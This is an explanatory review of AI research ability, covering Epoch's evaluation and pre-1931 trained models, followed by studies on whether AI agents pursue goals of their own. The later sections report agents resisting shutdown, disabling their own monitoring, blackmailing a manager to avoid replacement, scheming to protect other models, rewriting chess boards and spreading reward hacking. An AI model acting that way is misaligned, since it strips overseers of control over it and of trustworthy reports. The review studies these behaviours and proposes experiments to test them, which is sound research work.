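Models look much less inventive in Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the full standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

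On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. One organisation set the tasks and standards, but the result fits the earlier finding that experts rated AI-written research proposals below human ones.

Part of the contrast arises because OpenAI published only the problems its model made progress on, not the thousands where it failed, whereas Epoch's averages include every attempt. But mathematics also has two real advantages: the problem is already stated exactly, and a proof checker can identify a correct answer regardless of how it was found.

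Suppose each of a model's attempts has a 10% chance of producing a good idea. In 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of producing at least one, and a perfect checker will find it. Without a way to tell good ideas from bad, choosing one of the 20 at random succeeds only 10% of the time, no more often than keeping the first attempt. A model that rates its own work above better work would be a poor checker.

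*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes a related theoretical limit, adapting a proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why language models state falsehoods. Under their assumptions, a true statement missing from the training data looks much like countless false ones, so any learning method has almost no chance of discovering it. The paper instead assumes a small frontier of plausible conjectures and bounds how many discoveries a model can expect there compared with falsehoods. The proof checker Lean can reject false proofs quickly, but a biologist may need months in the laboratory to reject one false hypothesis.

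### Models that have read nothing recent

All the models in these cases were trained on modern research, which makes it hard to distinguish a new idea from a memorized one. Researchers can avoid this by training a model only on text from before a certain date and testing whether it can make later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a cutoff of 1911 to see whether a model could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Telling a modern model to forget what came later does not work reliably, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

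One of the largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether such models can come up with the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, or in the helicopter and photocopier patents of 1935 and 1942. In their first published tests, which are more modest, they gave models trained on the old text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. At least one model wrote a correct program, although its training text was older than the digital computer. That is impressive learning, but the model was using a language that people had already invented.

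Keeping later knowledge out of training data is difficult. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's training text included some facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. The developers also used a modern Claude model as the judge when they trained talkie to hold conversations, which may have introduced later ideas. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage in a model with a 1913 cutoff by asking it about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model correctly recalls an event from after 1913, its training data probably includes later text.

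If Talkie failed to find relativity, that would be weak evidence about the largest models. Talkie trained on less than 1% as many tokens as DeepSeek used for its recent model, and scanning errors lower the quality of its text. In a controlled comparison, training on ordinary scanned text gave only 30% of the performance of training on text that people had transcribed, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The DeepMind thought experiment, in which a model trains on as much pre-Newtonian text as today's models train on in total, can't be carried out because people had not written nearly that much.

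Success could also be misleading. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises the argument of Tom Zahavy, who considers Einstein's decisive leap to be the equivalence principle, the idea that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Einstein published that idea in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could have seen it in its training data. A 1904 cutoff would test whether a model could make the leap itself, and would also exclude special relativity from the training data.

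### Discoveries confirmed in the laboratory

In the experimental sciences, some AI predictions have held up in the laboratory, though the AI's role was usually narrower. Stokes, Yang and colleagues described an early case in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They trained a neural network on measurements of which molecules stopped *E. coli* from growing, then used it to search a library of existing compounds. The network picked out halicin, which chemists had studied as a possible diabetes drug. Halicin killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and worked against infections in mice.

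Nobody had known that halicin was an antibiotic, and the network learned this from measurements rather than from people's opinions. But people chose the question, the molecules and how to describe them, and the network found a new member of a category they had already defined.

Newer systems also propose explanations. Genewein and colleagues mention one from Google in which AI agents compare hypotheses in tournaments to find new uses for existing drugs. Some of its suggestions for leukaemia slowed the growth of cancer cells in laboratory dishes. In 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés asked the same system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading answer, that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, matched what his team had already found by experiment but not yet published. However, an earlier paper by the team had described how this DNA takes tails from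 viruses, so the idea was partly traceable to published work.

### What is left of the abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that models that learn from human concepts can recombine them but cannot form new ones. As part of this hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues suggested that rising benchmark scores probably reflect mastery of existing human knowledge. That part has failed in mathematics, where the proofs of 2026 went beyond what people knew, although people had defined the problems and built the checkers.

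The same researchers ask whether any superhuman results will come only from speed and memory. Speed helped, since nobody could write 17 million lines of Lean by hand in six weeks. It explains the August result less convincingly, because the central argument is short and mathematicians had known its ingredients for about half a century.

There is less evidence against the claim that models only recombine existing concepts. Experts have traced most of the methods they understand to earlier work, with a new step somewhere in the middle. The construction for the Unique Games Conjecture may be an exception, but even a completely new construction can be made of familiar concepts. These cases also don't show what imitation alone can do, because the models had been trained by trial and error as well.

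None of the cases tests whether AI can form new concepts from raw observation. Mathematical problems come with their concepts, such as the zeta function, already defined, whereas Kepler and Newton had to find the concepts that explained how the planets move. The transformers trained on planetary orbits learned something very like Kepler's ellipses, but they represented force well only when researchers restricted the models' input.

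Researchers disagree about whether this step needs anything beyond what models already do. Hector Zenil told Nautilus that compression, meaning a shorter description that explains the data, is "basically the history of science". If so, better compression should eventually produce new concepts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* examines whether some discoveries instead change which explanations are possible. Zahavy thinks Einstein's discovery did, because no observation had yet forced physicists to give up Newton's theory, and he attributes the discovery to Einstein's ability to imagine falling in a lift. One historical case cannot establish that a system needs a body to reach the same idea.

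*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. Because the laws are invented, no model can have read about them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes a similar approach and separately tests four steps of a physicist's work. One step is to turn a regularity into a rule that someone else can apply. To test for new concepts, the researchers would have to supply only raw readings, without naming quantities such as mass or force. A model would pass if it introduced a quantity of its own and used it to predict outcomes in situations unlike any it had observed.

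## Do AI agents act on goals of their own?

AI agents sometimes do things nobody asked them to do, such as interfering with their own shutdown. In most experiments, clearer instructions or a different setting greatly reduce this behaviour, which is evidence against the agents bringing a strong goal to every task. It is weaker evidence against a mild preference, because few of the experiments could have detected one.

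According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which its agents had misbehaved outside the laboratory. It suggested "benign" over-persistence as the cause of two of them, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

### Four explanations

Suppose an agent is halfway through cataloguing a museum's photographs when a message warns that its computer is about to shut down, and the agent postpones the shutdown. Its instructions may have been ambiguous, because the museum told it to finish the catalogue and to respect system messages without saying which mattered more. It may have been role-playing, since the scene resembles a story about a machine that refuses to be turned off. It may have been over-persistent, which means it recognised the order to stop but kept working because training had strongly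 rewarded finishing tasks. Or it may have a stable goal, such as staying in operation, that it would pursue in any job.

These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test:

| Explanation | Clearer instructions | Higher stakes for the agent | A different setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | The behaviour stops | Little change | It appears wherever two instructions conflict, even over trivial matters |
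| Role-play | Little change, unless they alter the story or the character | More of it, if the story becomes more dramatic | It fades in dull settings and varies with the character |
| Over-persistence | Less of it, but some remains | Little change | It stops once the task is finished |
| Stable goal | The agent may obey, but pursues the same outcome wherever the instructions leave room | More of it | The same outcome recurs in unrelated tasks and when there is no task |

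More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. The agent might also work out that staying on would help it finish the catalogue, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. That reasoning is compatible with ambiguity, persistence or a stable goal, so finding it in the agent's notes would not show which of these explanations apply.

### Shutdown tests before and after clearer instructions

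*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive test so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave each of 13 models a series of math problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

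The Palisade team then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions of the test and counted how often the model obeyed immediately.

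| Version of the test | Obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

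The first figure overstates the resistance because the team counted any other action as disobedience, including looking at the files or trying to submit the answers early. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version.

This is close to what the ambiguity explanation predicts. Resistance disappeared once the model knew which instruction took priority, and a threat to wipe the model did not bring it back. Grok 4's behaviour fits over-persistence better, since it resisted shutdown in about two thirds of Palisade's runs even after a fairly clear instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade considered both ambiguity and survival behaviour but said they "can't be the whole explanation". The article also reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance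 from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the position and the wording of the instruction, which may be why these figures differ so much from Thorstad's.

Gemini also showed signs of role-play. In a third of the runs where it disobeyed without an advance instruction, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% in the smaller number of runs where it disobeyed after receiving such an instruction. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game early may assume that this is the next puzzle.

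The DeepMind results don't rule out a mild preference for survival, as the team acknowledges. The team raised the stakes only after clarifying the instructions, when Gemini already obeyed every time. If the threat of being wiped would have raised disobedience from 16% to 20% under the vaguer instructions but had no visible effect under the clear ones, the experiment would have missed that increase.

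In the comments on the article, a critic argued that an agent doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it can work out during each task that it has to stay on to finish. One of the researchers replied that if a sentence in the instructions can override this reasoning, developers have a powerful and dangerous tool, but not an agent that is dangerous in its own right. The critic doubted that developers could write such a sentence for every harmful shortcut. The team agrees that the wording it used is not a general solution. The researcher also accepted that telling the model to obey the user's intent would probably not have worked here, because the model could not tell what the user intended.

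Thorstad compares this kind of obedience to that of a dog that picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would prefer to eat it unless its owner objects, and an agent could similarly prefer to finish its task unless someone asks it to stop. Thorstad also points out that Palisade used only one task, in which nobody could come to harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one of the 13 models.

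Some results are harder to explain as a conflict between the task and the shutdown. In an Anthropic experiment, models working for a fictional company learned that a manager planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most resorted to blackmail, even when they were given no explicit goal and told that the replacement had the same priorities. In their written reasoning, some distrusted the description of the new model, some invented rules that permitted self-preservation, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including the models' distrust of the set-up.

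A later study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz looked at models protecting other models, which does not help a model with its own task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The prompts in the later study did not stress it either, but Gemini 3 Flash still prevented the shutdown of another model with which it had interacted well. Neither ambiguity about the task nor persistence easily explains this, but imitation of people might.

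### The comparison with ape-language research

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think researchers have been too quick to infer hidden goals from experiments like these. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

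The psychologist Herbert Terrace began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim. He then recorded every interaction and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was a repeated plea for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues find four of the same weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming": reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. A researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser in the experiment behind a well-known story, in which GPT-4 decided to hire a person online and deceived them to get past a test for robots. Summerfield and colleagues also criticise a chess study that counted unexpected moves as possible attempts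 to cheat, although a model may just have played badly. But they accept the study's main finding about o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

They suggest a harmless control for shutdown tests. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model's choice of dessert varies as often as its choice between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown result shows only that it handles conflicting instructions inconsistently. If it resists shutdown much more often, something about shutdown affects its choice.

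Summerfield and colleagues criticize the blackmail experiment on similar grounds. The scenario blocked other ways for the model to reach its aim and put it under strong pressure, so the experiment showed that models can produce blackmail but not how often they would in ordinary work. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems. Some later studies have addressed part of their criticism. The DeepMind team compared versions of one test that differed in a few sentences, and its control without a conflict serves much the same purpose as the desserts.

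### Agents with no task

If agents have stable goals, they should be easiest to see when nobody has given the agents a task. As Boudry notes, a model does nothing between requests, but an operator can keep it running without giving it a task.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents on six models from four companies, three times per model. Szeider told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. They could store memories and send messages to the operator, but they could not act on the outside world. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final note in one cycle became its starting point in the next.

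The agents spent their time in three ways. In seven runs, they set up projects. One o3 agent invented an algorithm based on how ants leave scent trails, wrote the code for it and looked for mistakes. In another seven runs, agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. In the remaining four, they ran experiments on themselves. One Gemini agent, for example, incorrectly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle.

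The activity depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Three of the six models therefore did the same activity in every run, whereas any one model would have about a one in eleven chance of doing so if the 18 results were shuffled at random among the models. Szeider ran all the models at a temperature of 0.2 or below, which makes repeated runs more alike, but Grok 4 still did something different in each run at temperature 0.

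These tendencies are stable, but they are towards a kind of activity more than a particular outcome. GPT-5 built different things in different runs instead of pursuing the same result each time. The instructions also gave the agent some direction by describing it as "designed for continuous exploration" and telling it to choose what to explore. A model that always finds itself a project may be treating the freedom to choose as a poorly specified task.

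None of the agents asked for more abilities, complained about their limits or tried to continue after the run. This is mild evidence against a strong drive for power or survival. But the runs lasted only ten cycles, and the agents had little opportunity to gain power or prolong their survival.

Researchers can also look for motivation by offering models a choice of tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 welfare assessment, Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks when it could. In the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that would bring it a pleasant task. But Anthropic trains its models to avoid harm, so a dislike of harmful tasks is a poor example of a goal that nobody intended.

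### A social network for agents

In January 2026 a discussion site called Moltbook opened for AI agents only. Within days, accounts had founded a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw let people post as any agent. People may therefore have written or directed some of the posts, which many had taken as a sign that the agents had developed ideas and aims of their own.

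Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from automatic activity by looking at the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{gaps}}}{\mu_{\text{gaps}}}$$

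Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a score of 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same average but are less regular, so they give a score of 1.5. Li classed agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those with scores above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral topics. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Three topics, including Crustafarianism and claims of consciousness, started with irregular accounts. The first anti-human post came from an account in the middle range, but such posts became seven times rarer after the site went offline and owners had to reconnect their agents. Another popular theme, affectionate references to "my human", repeated a phrase from the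 site's instructions to agents.

Timing is an imperfect guide, because an agent may post irregularly due to technical faults, and one that posts regularly may still follow a personality file that its owner wrote. Li's main check on the method was the 44-hour shutdown, which the paper interprets in two conflicting ways. In one place, it concludes that people returned first, because 87.7% of accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. In another, it concludes that automatic agents returned before their owners, because 47.9% of accounts active over the first few days had regular timing. Accounts also look more regular than they are when measured over short periods. The evidence about where the viral posts started is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

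*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) examines three agents on the site whose timing rules out a person typing their posts. They described their own memory limits and turned old human ideas into working methods. For example, to check whether new software was safe, they adapted the chains of sources that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet. Lewis explains this without assuming the agents have a self. The software stores an agent's identity and memory in files, loads them each time the agent wakes, and lets the agent edit them.

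Memory files can let an agent keep a stable goal even when the model's parameters never change. If an agent's memory contains the line "keep the weekly newsletter going", the agent may return to the newsletter every time it runs. To find out whether the agent acquired the goal by itself, someone would have to check who first wrote that line.

Moltbook offers little evidence that agents were pursuing influence or approval. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents did not adapt their posts in response to feedback from other accounts, and that contact between agents did not make their posts more alike. An agent that wanted a following would probably write more of whatever attracted followers.

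### Cheating that spreads between agents

Seeing what other agents do can change an agent's behaviour more than a written rule does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the tests and allowed them to report the fault instead.

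Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw those cheats cheated too.

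Conflicting signals explain part of this. Some agents read in their team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with no earlier work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence in their instructions and 4 of 68 cheated without it. But clearing up the confusion with a note admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying by gpt-5.6-luna only from 95% to 81%. Persistence may explain some of the rest, because every honest program failed and cheating gave agents a way to finish.

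Vaid also tested whether the cheating lasted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. All the copies had the same parameters, so the extra cheating came mainly from what was in the conversation, not from a lasting goal in the model. In Anthropic's 2025 study, by contrast, the model learned to cheat during training, which changed its parameters.

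In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Differences this large are much more consistent with agents responding to their circumstances than with agents pursuing a goal they keep across situations.

Whether an agent cheated still depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It followed the rule more consistently than the other models broke it. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The tasks were also all programming problems with one bad test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

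### Whether goals grow more consistent with ability

More capable agents might pursue goals of their own more often, even if current ones rarely do. Two studies seem to disagree about whether models become more consistent as they become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

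They then tested whether a single scale of values could account for a model's choices. On this scale, each outcome x has an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for some randomness. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot's average value is 1 higher than another outcome's and the square root is also 1, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

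The scale fitted larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, while the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave their most valued answer over 60% of the time.

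Some of the preferences were unwelcome. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to changes in their values, but less favourable to gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. But the models only stated preferences about imaginary outcomes, and gave nothing up by doing so. A model that plays one character well would also give consistent answers. The values of different models became more alike as the models grew, and the researchers suspect that shared pretraining data is the cause.

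Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose two agents should each set a greenhouse to 20°C. The first always sets it to 23°C. The second sets it to 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first agent's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second agent's settings average 20°C, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

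Across science questions, programming and safety tests, the share of error that was random rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Model size had a less clear effect. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were more random or showed no clear change. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. A model with a strong goal of staying on should have been more predictable.

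Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, and argues that a systematic mistake may come from a lack of ability rather than a different aim. In the replies, the researchers accept that some of their wording overstated the implications. One of them suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

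The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues look at a model's choices as a whole, and combine repeated answers so that randomness matters less. Hägele and colleagues look only at errors, and randomness is what they want to measure. A larger model can also become less random overall while randomness makes up a greater share of its remaining errors, as in this imaginary case:

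| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | 30 | 4 |
| Random error | 10 | 6 |
| Total error | 40 | 10 |
| Random share of the error | 25% | 60% |

The tasks also differ in length. A model can choose between two outcomes by writing a single letter, but repairing software takes a long series of actions, and an early difference can change all the later ones. A model could therefore have steady preferences and still pursue them erratically over a long task.

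Neither measure is enough to identify a goal by itself. In the first version of DeepMind's shutdown test, Gemini disobeyed in 93% of runs, but clearer instructions removed the behaviour. Consistent behaviour is good evidence of a stable goal only if it persists when the wording and setting change.

### Testing all four explanations together

The best experiment would vary the wording, the stakes and the setting at the same time, because most studies have changed only one or two of them. Researchers would give one model several unrelated jobs, such as translating letters and checking invoices. Partway through, a notice would announce that something was about to stop. In half of the runs it would be the model itself. In the other half it would be an ordinary program, such as a dictionary tool, whose loss would set the job back by the same amount. If R is the share of runs in which the agent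 interferes, then

$$\text{effect of its own survival} = R(\text{model stops}) - R(\text{ordinary program stops})$$

If an agent interferes in 30% of the runs where it can save itself and 30% of the runs where it can save the dictionary, it is protecting the job. If it interferes in only 10% of the dictionary runs, protecting the job doesn't explain the 20-point difference.

The researchers would also vary the clarity of the instructions, the threat (a short pause or permanent deletion), the tone (a routine notice or a dramatic message) and whether the job was already finished. Two versions of each would make 32 combinations, and running each combination 500 times would take 16,000 runs, fewer than Vaid used. The vaguer instructions should still produce some disobedience, as DeepMind's middle version did, so that a small effect of the stakes could be detected.

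If ambiguity is the cause, interference should disappear with clear instructions and be equally common for the model and the dictionary. If the cause is role-play, interference should depend on the tone. If the model is being over-persistent, some interference should remain despite clear instructions but stop once the job is finished. If the model has a stable goal of staying on, it should interfere more when the threat is permanent, even in a dull setting with the job finished, and in both translation and bookkeeping.

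The notices would have to look real, because a model that suspects it is being tested may treat the shutdown as a puzzle. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a write-up of a small replication of the DeepMind work, suggests making the shutdown look like a system fault and including realistic requests to save work. Researchers could also compare runs where the model's reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

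Survival is only one possible goal, so the researchers should record other side effects and look for any outcome that recurs across jobs. They should also train one copy of the model to favour something harmless, such as saving files in a blue folder, and give it the same jobs. If the experiment could not detect that known preference, finding no preference in the ordinary model would be very weak evidence that it has none.
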